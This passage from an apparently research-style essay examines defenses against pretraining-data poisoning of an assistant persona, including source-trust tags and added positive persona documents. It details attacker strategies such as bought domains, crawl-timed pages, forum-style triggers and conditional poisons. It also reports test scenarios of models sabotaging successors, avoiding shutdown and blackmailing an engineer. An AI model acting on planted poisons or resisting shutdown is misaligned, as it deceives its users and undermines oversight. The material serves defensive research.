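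The two sets of experiments also qualify MeCo's results. Fan and colleagues tagged 90% of documents throughout training, left the rest untagged, and used no cooldown. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched one trained ordinarily on 100 billion. They could not reproduce MeCo's gain with its own schedule, and they suggest that differences in data, model and test software may be responsible. Their own gain appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples, with the tagged model scoring 47.8 and the ordinary one 46.7. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7, which fits what Higuchi and colleagues found with short prompts.

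To serve as a defense, the tag has to come before the text. A language model predicts each token only from what precedes it, so a tag at the end can't affect how it predicts the claim. Fan and colleagues also tried putting the tag at the end, so that the model had to predict a document's topic or quality after reading it. This saved up to 20% of the training tokens.

Developers cut long documents into pieces that fit the model's input, so a tag placed only at the start of a document leaves the later pieces untagged. Fan's group repeated the tag at the start of every piece in both of its studies. Developers also pack several short documents into one input. Unless they block attention between these documents, as Gao and colleagues did for speed and quality, a trusted tag on one document remains visible while the model learns from an untrusted document after it.

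### Choices for the defender

Tagging by site takes little work, but a single site can contain text that deserves different levels of trust. The most common sites in the web collection that Gao and colleagues used include Wikipedia, newspapers, a fan fiction archive and several discussion forums. A comment under a newspaper article would inherit the newspaper's tag. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* cites earlier research on poisoning through Wikipedia, and reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern corpus. A developer who trusted only Wikipedia would have very little trusted text and would still be exposed to poisoning.

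The developer could deal with comments by tagging them separately from the article on the same page. They would have to split the two while converting pages to plain text, since the conversion discards the layout that distinguishes them. Tagging individual sentences worked for Korbak's team, so frequent tags within a document are at least practical.

Someone has to decide which sites deserve trust, and this is easier because, as Gao and colleagues report, the most common 2% of sites supply 65% of the web text. A developer could review those sites and give every other site the lowest trust level by default. That level would then contain about a third of the text, much of it honest and useful. An attacker who buys an established site also acquires its trust level.

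**The tag for post-training and use.** The developer could post-train Heron with no tag, with the tag of a trusted source such as its own documentation, or with a new tag reserved for the assistant. With no tag, Heron draws on the average over all sources, and the earlier labeling accomplishes little. With a new tag, the model has learned nothing under that tag except what post-training provides. The trusted source's tag makes the best use of the pretraining, provided that Heron's conversations always begin with it. Anyone running a model with public weights can drop the tag. The developer should also strip tags from users' messages, because a user who can type an untrusted source's tag might bring back what the model learned from that source.

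MeCo's cooldown, the untagged final stage of training, uses an ordinary sample of the data, which would include its share of the poison. If an attacker has planted 250 documents, about 25 will fall in an untagged 10%. If the attacker has planted 2,500, the untagged part will contain about 250, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their simple backdoors. In MeCo these documents would also come last, with little clean text after them. A developer can avoid this by filling the untagged part from trusted sources only, though the model may then handle informal writing less well when there is no tag. A developer who is certain that the tag will always be present could try training without untagged text, but if the tag ever went missing, the model would collapse, as the one trained only on tagged text did.

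### Leakage, with numbers

Suppose 250 low-trust documents say that Heron answers in nautical miles, and 50 trusted documents say that it answers in kilometers. Assume, unrealistically, that the model repeats each claim in proportion to the number of documents that make it. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

Without a tag, a question about Heron's units is five times as likely to have come from a low-trust document as from a trusted one, so the poison's claim gets a weight of 250 / 300, or 83%. Under the trusted tag, only the 50 trusted documents count, and the poison's weight is 0%.

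Real models will fall somewhere in between because tags leak into one another. A simple way to quantify the leakage is to treat the answer under the trusted tag as a blend, with a share L taken from the untagged average and the rest from trusted documents alone. If L is 0.2, the poison's weight is 0.2 × 83%, or about 17%.

Without some leakage, Heron would know only what trusted documents contain, and it needs many facts that appear only on forums and small websites. Its developer needs it to carry over information on rope knots or old software from low-trust pages, but not their descriptions of Heron, and a single tag can't make that distinction.

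The form of leakage also matters. In a blend, an attacker who plants ten times as many documents gains little, because the untagged average is then 2,500 / 2,550, or 98%, and the poison's weight under the trusted tag is still just under 20%. But leakage might instead work as a discount, with each low-trust document counting as a fifth of a trusted one. The original 250 would then count as 50, matching the 50 trusted documents, and the poison's weight would be 50%. With 2,500 documents it would be 91%. A test of source tags should therefore vary the number of poisoned documents, since testing only one number can't distinguish the two kinds of leakage.

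Developers can strengthen a tag after training by amplifying its effect on the model's predictions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi computed the predictions with and without the tag and amplified the difference by a factor of 1.5. In the blend example, the odds of the poison's claim are 5 to 1 without the tag and 1 to 5 with it. Amplification brings the odds to 1 to 25, and the poison's weight falls from 17% to about 4%. The method requires two predictions for every token, and it also exaggerates everything else that distinguishes trusted text from the average, including its style. Fan and colleagues tested it on small base models that continued passages about health and history, a very different setting from a deployed assistant.

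The example changes if no trusted document mentions Heron's units. Under the trusted tag, the model then falls back on whatever it generally expects of an assistant. Suppose this expectation gives nautical miles a weight of 5%. All the documents that mention the units support the poison, so the untagged average is 100%, and the blend gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%. If leakage instead works as a discount on documents, the discount has no effect because no documents contradict the poison, and the poison's weight could approach 100%.

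Units of distance are a favorable case because a model has a strong general prior about them, but it has none about which yacht builder Heron would recommend. If 250 pages name one and no trusted page mentions the subject, the model may have no other answer to give under any tag, and amplifying the tag doesn't help when the predictions with and without it agree. A conditional poison can exploit the same lack of contrary evidence even when trusted documents cover the subject, because fifty pages stating that Heron answers in kilometers do not contradict a page stating that it switches to nautical miles when the user mentions a boat.

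## Whether source labels keep the model from believing the poison

Besides tying a planted claim to its source, a label could let the model learn how reliable that source is. A model trained on data in which the sailing forum is often wrong might then absorb less of the forum's later claims. No published experiment appears to have planted descriptions of an assistant under one source tag and then tested the assistant under another. The evidence comes from other kinds of claims, and nearly all of it from fine-tuning.

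### Tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model absorbs more from a source that has been right before. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Each statement matched an alias to a person and began with one of two random six-character tags.

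In the first stage, the model trained on tagged statements about aliases and on questions and answers about the same aliases, which showed how reliable each tag was. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Statements with the unreliable tag never agreed with them, so one might say that abc was Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK.

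The next stage contained only statements about new aliases. Afterward, the model answered questions about those aliases better when their statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. The training loss was practically the same for both tags, so nothing in this stage rewarded the difference. The test questions contained no tags, so the tags' earlier record had changed how much of each statement the model absorbed into its general knowledge.

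This kind of protection matters most for claims that no trusted page contradicts, such as which yacht builder Heron recommends, because conditioning on a trusted tag can fail on them. If the forum's tag has a bad record, the model could still take in less of the claim.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly which person an alias stood for, it answered better from statements under a third tag, which it had never seen before the last stage, than from statements under the reliable tag. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. If a developer labels documents by domain name, an attacker's newly registered site would also carry an unfamiliar tag. Giving every unreviewed site the same low-trust tag avoids the problem.

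The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank with larger batches (more examples per update) and disappeared when each update used almost the whole dataset, although the model also learned less overall in those runs. A much smaller model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed the effect weakly, so the effect doesn't depend on ordinary pretraining. All the data was artificial, and the team left testing on realistic training data for future work.

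A bigger obstacle for a defender is that the model can't see from a tag that the developer distrusts a source. It can learn to distrust the source only if the source is often wrong about things that other documents settle. Forums are usually right about knots and old software, so a low-trust tag would mostly cover accurate pages, and the model would learn that pages with that tag are usually reliable. When Krasheninnikov's team made the tags uninformative, with half of the statements under each tag correct, the model treated the tags alike.

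The developer could manufacture evidence that low-trust pages are unreliable about assistants by inventing a few hundred assistants, putting false descriptions of them under the low-trust tag, and putting accurate descriptions with matching conversations under the trusted one. The model might then learn to discount descriptions of assistants in low-trust pages while still learning about other subjects, such as knots, from them. It might instead learn to discount those pages on every subject, or only when they describe the invented assistants. Nobody seems to have tried this.

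Krasheninnikov's team also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to identify which tag had introduced an alias. With their usual word order, the classifiers did no better than guessing. The tag therefore probably affects the model while it is learning a claim, and the model doesn't look up the claim's source when it answers. If so, a developer who discovers after pretraining that a site was poisoned can't expect to weaken the model's belief in the site's old claims by teaching it to distrust the site's tag.

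### Warnings written into the documents

A warning in plain words might work better than an arbitrary string because the model already knows what the words mean. Krasheninnikov et al. ran a small test of this, replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipping the stage that establishes a track record. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

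*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of warnings. It studies synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers generate thousands of varied documents that presuppose a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and train a model on them. The researchers typically trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They counted the model as believing the claim if its answers fitted the claim better than the truth, and they included indirect tests such as writing code for a smart oven. This training is close to what a descriptive poison tries to do, except that the claims were about the world and not about the model.

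The team tested 24 false claims, from plausible news to absurdities such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. In one experiment they began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false, and in another they added a passage pointing out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When the team asked whether such a document was trustworthy, though, the model noticed the disclaimer and identified the document as false.

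More conspicuous wording, which attributed the document to a country called Makebelievistan, did no better. Moving the warning into chat transcripts, where it might be expected to affect the model more, didn't improve the results either.

The apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them so that the claims came from famous people and institutions, from invented ones, or from no identifiable source, and the model believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another, both of which an attacker controls.

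This doesn't contradict the result with aliases. The famous institutions had whatever reputation pretraining had given them, but nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that claims from one kind of source were true more often than claims from another. Krasheninnikov's tags, by contrast, had accompanied true or false claims about hundreds of aliases before the test began.

Most descriptive poisons are plausible claims, the kind on which warnings had little effect. The more probability a model assigned to a false answer before training, the more easily Slocum's team could implant it, and this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Heron may not exist yet when an attacker writes a poison about it, and the web contains little to contradict a claim about its units or its favorite yacht builder. An attacker would have trouble only with an absurd claim, such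 as that Heron measures distance in bananas.

One kind of label did prevent belief. The team trained the model on chats whose system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the team removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The team suggests that training had changed the model's role-playing but not its ordinary truthful character. When the same instruction appeared at the top of a document, it stopped the model from believing the absurd claims. For the other claims, it lowered belief on the team's hardest test but did not prevent it.

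Ideally, a source tag would make the model treat a forum post as the speech of a forum user, much as it treats a villain's lines in a play. Pretraining may already have taught a model what bylines, genre labels and the names of satirical sites imply, because these are common on the web, while bare statements that a document is false are rare. A tag in a familiar form could do better than Slocum's disclaimers, though the credibility experiment is a reason not to count on it.

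### Masked tags

Synthetic document fine-tuning already uses something close to a source tag. Slocum's team began every generated document with the same short marker and masked it from the loss, as in source labeling. Without the marker, the fine-tuned model kept bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained on documents about a particular drug might cite that drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the data reduced these mentions, and the masked marker reduced them further because the model learned to raise the subject only when the marker was present.

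The marker had almost no effect on belief. In ordinary chats without it, the model still answered as if the claim were true. The team wanted this result, but a defender would not. The marker also made the claim harder to find. Models trained without it could sometimes say what they had recently been trained on, while those trained with it almost never could when asked a single question. Heron might likewise stop volunteering remarks about nautical miles and not mention them when testers ask about its unusual habits, yet still use them whenever someone asks for a distance. Testers should therefore ask for distances and not rely on asking Heron about itself.

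The experiment was a harsh test because half of the training data concerned a single claim, no document contradicted it, and there was no trusted tag to set at test time. In the same setup, belief typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so the result is weak evidence about whether a tag would keep a few hundred documents from instilling a belief.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report that under some conditions a prefix can confine a model's belief in a claim to prompts that include the prefix. They wanted one model that would believe whatever fact someone placed in a marked block at the start of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false. They put a block stating the relevant fact before each document and excluded the block from the loss.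 The model's behavior without the block is the result that matters for a defense.

After training on documents alone, the model showed substantial belief in the claims even without the block. Measured belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 at the lowest of three learning rates (the size of each training update) and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. Sutradhar and Roger then added ordinary requests with the original model's answers, some with no block and some with an empty or irrelevant one. This chat data made up only 5.6% of the final mixture. At the lowest learning rate, belief without the block now stayed at the untrained model's level throughout. At both higher rates it still rose, even though all three rates worked equally well when the block was present.

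Data that shows the model how to behave without the low-trust label may matter as much as the label, and it need not mention the poison's subject. Training settings also matter, so a label that works in one run may fail in another, even if both look equally successful by ordinary measures.

The experiment is still optimistic about source tags because the block contained the claim itself. A model that has just read that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished needs to store very little to predict an article about its disappearance. A tag naming a sailing forum contains no information about Heron's units, so the model has to store the claim in its weights. The added answers also came from a model that had never seen the false claims. A developer whose model was poisoned during pretraining doesn't have such a model, and would have to use text from trusted sources or answers written by people.

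Some leakage remained as a general rise in credulity, which a test asking only about the poisoned claims would miss. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various invented minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Their trained model, tested without the block, gave 11.6%. Models trained in the usual way on documents about one false fact each, with no block, averaged 34.3%. The block seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the rise seen with ordinary training, though the two kinds of model trained on different numbers of facts and documents.

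### How far fine-tuning predicts pretraining

The failure of written warnings is only weak evidence that source tags would also fail. A tag used throughout pretraining appears on billions of documents, and learning what it implies about their style, subject and accuracy helps the model predict them. A warning that appears only in a fine-tuning set, always on documents about one claim, gives the model little chance to learn what the warning implies. It also has to counteract thousands of repetitions of the claim in a short time, whereas a web attacker's pages are scattered among trillions of tokens.

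However, source labels may not keep the model from believing the poison. A model fine-tuned on a document with a warning can reduce its loss by storing the claim as a plain fact, just as it can with a tagged page in pretraining, and this seems to have happened in Slocum's experiments. The gains that Gao and colleagues measured on untagged questions also suggest that labels can fail in this way.

The defense relies on starting conversations with the tag of a different, trusted source, and none of these studies of belief tested that. Slocum's team and Sutradhar and Roger measured what happened without a label, and Krasheninnikov's team asked untagged questions. A trusted tag could work better than no tag if it leads the model to draw on documents that contradict the poison. It could also make no difference if the model has stored the claim as a fact.

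An experiment to settle this would train models from scratch on real web text, with at least a billion parameters, the size at which Krasheninnikov's effect appeared. All the poison would describe an invented assistant and come from low-trust sites. The runs would differ in their labels:

| Labels during pretraining | What the run would show |
|---|---|
| None | How strong the poison is without a defense |
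| Trust tags assigned by site | The effect of the defense |
| Trust tags assigned at random, with the poison always tagged low-trust | The effect of conditioning alone, since the tags have no track record |
| Written warnings on low-trust documents | Whether consistent use through pretraining rescues warnings |

The testers would then prompt the model for the behavior under the trusted tag, under the low-trust tag and with no tag, before and after post-training. They would repeat the runs with 250, 1,000 and several thousand poisoned documents to see which form the leakage takes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model needs about 20 billion tokens per run. A research group could easily do this, since Souly and colleagues trained dozens of models from scratch, some of them much larger.

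A smaller experiment would start from a model already trained with site tags. The researchers would fine-tune one copy on poison tagged as coming from a respected site and another on the same poison tagged as coming from an anonymous message board, then ask both about the assistant under the same trusted tag. If both repeated the claim equally often, pretraining with the tags would have added little protection, and a developer would have good reason to work on other defenses. If they differed, the full experiment would be worth running.

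### Attacks on the labels

An attacker who knows that Heron always answers under a trusted tag will try to get the poison under that tag. In the earlier worked example, 250 low-trust pages listed nautical miles, 50 trusted pages listed kilometers, and a leakage of 0.2 gave the poison a weight of 17%. If the attacker places 25 of the 250 pages on trusted sites, the poison makes up 25 of the 75 pages under the trusted tag, or 33%. With the same leakage, its weight rises from 17% to 0.8 × 33% + 0.2 × 83%, or about 43%.

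The experiments with aliases suggest that this could be worse than the arithmetic implies. Krasheninnikov's team repeated their test with the reliable tag correct 95% of the time. The model absorbed the false statements under that tag more than the true statements under the unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. Labels can therefore strengthen a poison that reaches a trusted source, because they give it a reputation that an unlabeled page wouldn't have.

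Attackers can get onto a trusted site by editing Wikipedia, for example, or by buying web addresses that published datasets still point to. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes the second attack, which comes from Carlini and colleagues. If a developer assigns source labels by web address, a purchased address keeps its former owner's label. To prevent this, the developer would have to check when a site changed hands, or trust only copies of its pages saved before some date.

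Public comments are cheaper, and under tagging by site they would get the host page's tag, although the comment study did not test this. Needing a trusted host only modestly raises the number of pages an attacker must attempt. The most common 2% of sites supply 65% of web text. If the same share of the surviving pages were on trusted sites, the earlier estimate of 190,000 attempted pages for 250 documents would rise to about 290,000. Large sites may moderate comments more strictly, which would raise the figure further. Advertisements, the other way to put text on someone else's page, appear not to work, because the study found that their main content is missing from the plain text that crawlers extract.

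The attacker may not need to publish on the trusted site. A newspaper reporter could write in good faith that sailors have noticed Heron's preference for nautical miles, and the article would carry the newspaper's tag. Developers can create the same problem if they use a language model to rewrite forum pages into cleaner prose and label the output as their own synthetic data. Any poisoned claim in those pages then gets the trust level of the developer's data. Rewritten text should keep the tag of the page it came from.

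A patient attacker could instead build a good record for a site it controls. The site could publish accurate release notes and reviews of AI products, which the rest of the web confirms, and occasionally add a false claim about Heron. If each site has its own tag, training should teach the model to believe this one. A single attacker would have much more trouble getting the model to trust a low-trust tag shared by millions of sites, which is a reason to prefer coarse tags despite their smaller learning benefit.

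**Poison in the untagged phase.** If a developer fills an untagged final phase like MeCo's with the newest crawl, attackers can easily target it by publishing many pages shortly before the expected crawl date. This is another reason to fill that phase only from trusted sources. Documents can also lose their labels by accident, for example when a purchased dataset arrives without web addresses, so the developer should give the low-trust tag to anything of unknown origin.

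**Even when Heron's conversations begin with the trusted tag, the rest of the prompt can suggest a low-trust source.** If a user pastes in a long forum thread and asks for a comment, the prompt looks like a forum page, and the model may draw on what it learned from such pages. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a trigger typical of the forum, such as its way of quoting earlier posts. When Heron works as an agent that reads web pages, the attacker can write both the page in the training data and the page that Heron reads later.

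Sutradhar and Roger's results show that a prefix can strongly affect which claims a model acts on. After training on ten thousand facts, their model acted as if a false fact in the prefix block were true on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model, even though it had never trained on the facts it was asked about. A low-trust tag in a retrieved page could bring back stored claims in a similar way. Stripping tags from incoming text prevents exact copies, but no filter can remove everything that makes a page look like a forum. Tests of the defense should therefore include each trigger inside pasted forum pages and late in long conversations, as well as in short questions directly after the trusted tag.

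## Adding accurate descriptions of the intended persona

In the worked example of leakage, 50 trusted pages stating that Heron answers in kilometers provided most of the protection. The developer is responsible for writing such pages before Heron's release.

The pages can also cover subjects that trusted sites never mention. The best-controlled evidence on adding such documents comes from Tice and colleagues, whose study involved no attacker.

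### How Tice and colleagues built their corpus

The team first had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write a test based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the tested model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The misaligned action always offers something useful for a wide range of goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The team asked each question in four wordings, with the options in both orders, and told the tested model that it was an AI.

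Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts. For each of these, several language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents also explain why the AI did not take the other action. They take the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The collection held 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, with roughly two million tokens per scenario showing the aligned action. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook. The team generated no documents for these, so it could use them to test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not target.

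The team then trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format. One model trained on ordinary data. For another, the team used a keyword filter to remove most text about AI, including fiction about hostile machines, and repeated some of the remaining documents to replace it. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The last two models trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, all negative for one model and all positive for the other.

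The table gives the share of scenarios in which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus positive documents | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% looks more like random choice than a tendency to misbehave. The ordinary model was also the most likely to favor an option because of its position. Presenting the options in both orders cancels that bias but pulls the score toward 50%, so the ordinary model may look worse in this table than it is. The model trained on positive documents scored 9% and 6%, which neither random choice nor position bias could produce. It had to choose the aligned action consistently, including in scenarios for which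 the corpus had no documents.

### Why adding beat removing

Filtering left the model with hardly any text about AI systems making difficult decisions. Tice and colleagues suggest that it therefore had little information about why an AI might deceive or seek power, or why it shouldn't. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered model's answers as an AI were closer to chance than the other models' answers. The positive documents supplied some of the missing information, since many of them show an AI considering the misaligned action, seeing its appeal and choosing the aligned one.

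That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the team did not test positive documents without the temptation. A simpler explanation is that the documents closely resembled the questions. Two other mixes, both added in midtraining, support this. One contained 5,219 public-domain stories (about 881 million tokens) rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the scenario documents. Most of the text in long stories is plot and scenery, and a model of this size may not be able to apply a lesson from a low-stakes adventure to a question about sabotaging its successor.

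Adding the positive documents to filtered rather than unfiltered data lowered the misaligned share from 9.2% to 4.2% on the article scenarios and from 5.9% to 4.0% on the textbook ones. The team judged this gain too small to justify filtering at scale, which also removes useful text. For example, the team's keyword list caught a news report on a university's public discussion of military ethics. The result is encouraging for a defender who has already accepted that some poison will get through. But it doesn't show that added documents overcome a planted claim, since the text that the filter removed was ordinary discussion of AI, most of it with no single message.

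### When to add the documents

The team also tried adding the documents late. One variant added them only in midtraining, as about 500 million tokens. Another added them only at the end of base-model training, in an extra billion tokens. Half of those tokens were synthetic, and half were repeated from midtraining so that the model would retain what it had learned there. The table shows the misaligned share on the article scenarios, with the share on the textbook scenarios in brackets.

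| When the positive documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 44.7% (39.6%) | 30.9% (21.7%) |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% (5.9%) | 4.2% (4.0%) |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% (4.3%) | 2.3% (0.8%) |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% (0.6%) | 2.8% (1.5%) |

In base models, adding the documents late in training worked at least as well as adding them throughout, with a tenth of the synthetic text. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout did best, but the model that had seen them only in the final stage came close. Adding them late also lets a developer revise the corpus and try again without repeating months of pretraining. Even the amount of text used in midtraining may be more than necessary, because the share of misaligned responses usually settled early in that stage.

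Negative documents also had a larger effect when they were added late. They raised the misaligned share on the article scenarios to 51% when spread throughout training, 67% when added in midtraining and 74% when added in the final stage. On the textbook scenarios, spreading them throughout had no effect, but adding them in the final stage raised the share to 68%. This supports the earlier warning about late poison. The model trained on negative documents from the start became noticeably more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on them, and this result remains unexplained.

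### What the documents cost

Tice and colleagues ran seven standard tests of ability on the post-trained models. The average score fell from 49% with ordinary data to 45% with positive documents throughout, and to 47% when they appeared only in midtraining or at the end. Including the documents throughout lowered scores by 11 points on a test of physical common sense and by 11 on easy science questions, but did not lower the score for following instructions. Tice and colleagues describe general knowledge as largely unaffected. It fell only from 53% to 51% with documents throughout, but it fell to 47% with either form of late insertion.

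Good behavior in the text doesn't seem to have caused the loss, since adding negative documents throughout lowered the average to 46%. The team points out that the creators of its web data had tuned their selection for several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. It also says that chance differences between training runs may be responsible. Models trained on filtered data averaged 48%, and adding positive documents lowered that by at most one point.

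The team trained each model once, because a run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000. Its error bars, typically a point or two, measure variation between prompts but not between training runs. This matters little for a drop from 45% to 9%, but it leaves the order of the late-insertion variants and a two-point loss of ability uncertain. The test is also a poor measure of how an assistant would behave in use. Choosing between two written options measures what the model predicts an AI would do, and 6.9-billion-parameter models can't carry out the long tasks in which a real assistant might misbehave.

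### What happened in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 of the positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of negative documents, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the documents' effect.

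On the two-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. In conversations, the positive and negative documents mostly gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. The negative documents did better than the positive ones on one benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare. In tasks where the model acted through tools, the three models' averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of text about AI misbehavior makes the subject more salient, so later training can teach good conduct with fewer examples.

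Anthropic reports better results with documents about Claude's constitution, a long text that sets out the character and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reported on a new version in January 2026 that was meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on generated documents about the constitution, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

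A large corpus that emphasized stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Another mix, of more than 300 million tokens, lowered it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. The documents did not mention blackmail or resemble the test. Separately, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement also persisted through harmlessness reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods, along with other changes to its training, on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

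The two companies' results are easier to reconcile than they look. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about no particular assistant, while Anthropic used documents that explain one assistant's principles at length. The blackmail test was also one of the few in which OpenAI's positive documents clearly worked better than the negative ones. Anthropic's later training included some data on good conduct, while OpenAI's did not. Neither company published an experiment that would separate these possible causes, and Anthropic's methods depend on training data and tests that outsiders can't inspect.

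*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar trial on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a corpus built from a short list of desired traits. Fine-tuning on chats instilled the traits robustly, even in situations far from the training examples. The project follows work by Li and colleagues, in which documents about a model's specification changed what the model learned from later chat training.

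The most recent evidence is also the least favorable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens, mixing documents about the clerk with equal amounts of ordinary text, and then fine-tuned the models on examples of the task.

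When every example was consistent with both the charter and the cheapest choice, the documents determined which motive the largest model adopted. The model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. That figure fell to 13% when the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew. Yet this model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so a developer who checked its persona by asking about its values would have missed the change.

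The charter also had two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed them 19% of the time without charter documents and 53% of the time with 190 million tokens of them. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gain shrank in both models when the team replaced documents that worked through examples of these two rules with the same amount of general description. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the rules left out of the fine-tuning examples less and less as fine-tuning went on.

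### Generating the documents

Anthropic's procedure is the fullest public account of how to produce such a corpus. It starts from the constitution, and a model does the writing in five steps:

1. List about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts or podcast transcripts.
2. Split each type into narrower ones, for example a French podcast known for its doubts about AI progress. This gives several thousand.
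3. Draft several documents of each narrower type in one session, with the constitution in view, so that the model can make them differ.
4. Give each draft to a fresh copy of the model, which checks it against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Score the results for consistency with the constitution and discard the poor ones.

Most of the effort in writing these documents goes into varying them. Language models tend to reuse the same few openings and surnames, so the instructions ban several names. Repetition would waste tokens, since Kutasov and colleagues credit part of the documents' effect to their mixture of formats. Berglund and colleagues similarly found that a model learned from paraphrases what it did not learn from identical copies.

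Chat transcripts are a poor substitute for documents. Kutasov's team turned each set of documents into questions and answers with the same content, and found that models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The team attributes the gap to pretraining, which accustoms a model to learning facts from documents, whereas chats mostly teach it how to use facts. A chat in which the assistant recites unfamiliar facts about itself might even teach it to make things up.

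### Choosing what the corpus covers

**Situations.** A corpus should cover every kind of conduct the developer wants to preserve, because the evidence is mixed on whether training on some situations transfers to distant ones. Tice and colleagues' positive documents barely changed their models' scores on broad personality traits such as openness and extraversion. A developer can generate situations from each clause of the specification, as Anthropic does, or from a set of test questions, as Tice's team did. Using test questions covers known worries better, but it makes the test less informative unless some questions are kept out of the corpus.

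Specifications also tend to leave out dull facts, such as units, default languages, preferred suppliers or whom Heron works for. Documents about these facts are easy to write, and given the results with the charter, they should include worked examples as well as general statements. Hu and colleagues found that descriptions worked at least as well as demonstrations for a poison, but their poison tied one fixed command to a trigger, whereas the model has to work out which crew qualifies under the charter's rules.

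Documents can show the assistant being tempted and refusing, or show it only behaving well. The corpora that worked best in Tice's and Anthropic's experiments both gave reasons for the assistant's behavior. Kutasov's team has direct evidence that reasons help, though from chat fine-tuning. Training on transcripts in which the assistant simply declined to do something unethical lowered its misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its values in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%. It is hard to explain why the assistant behaves well without mentioning the bad behavior it avoids.

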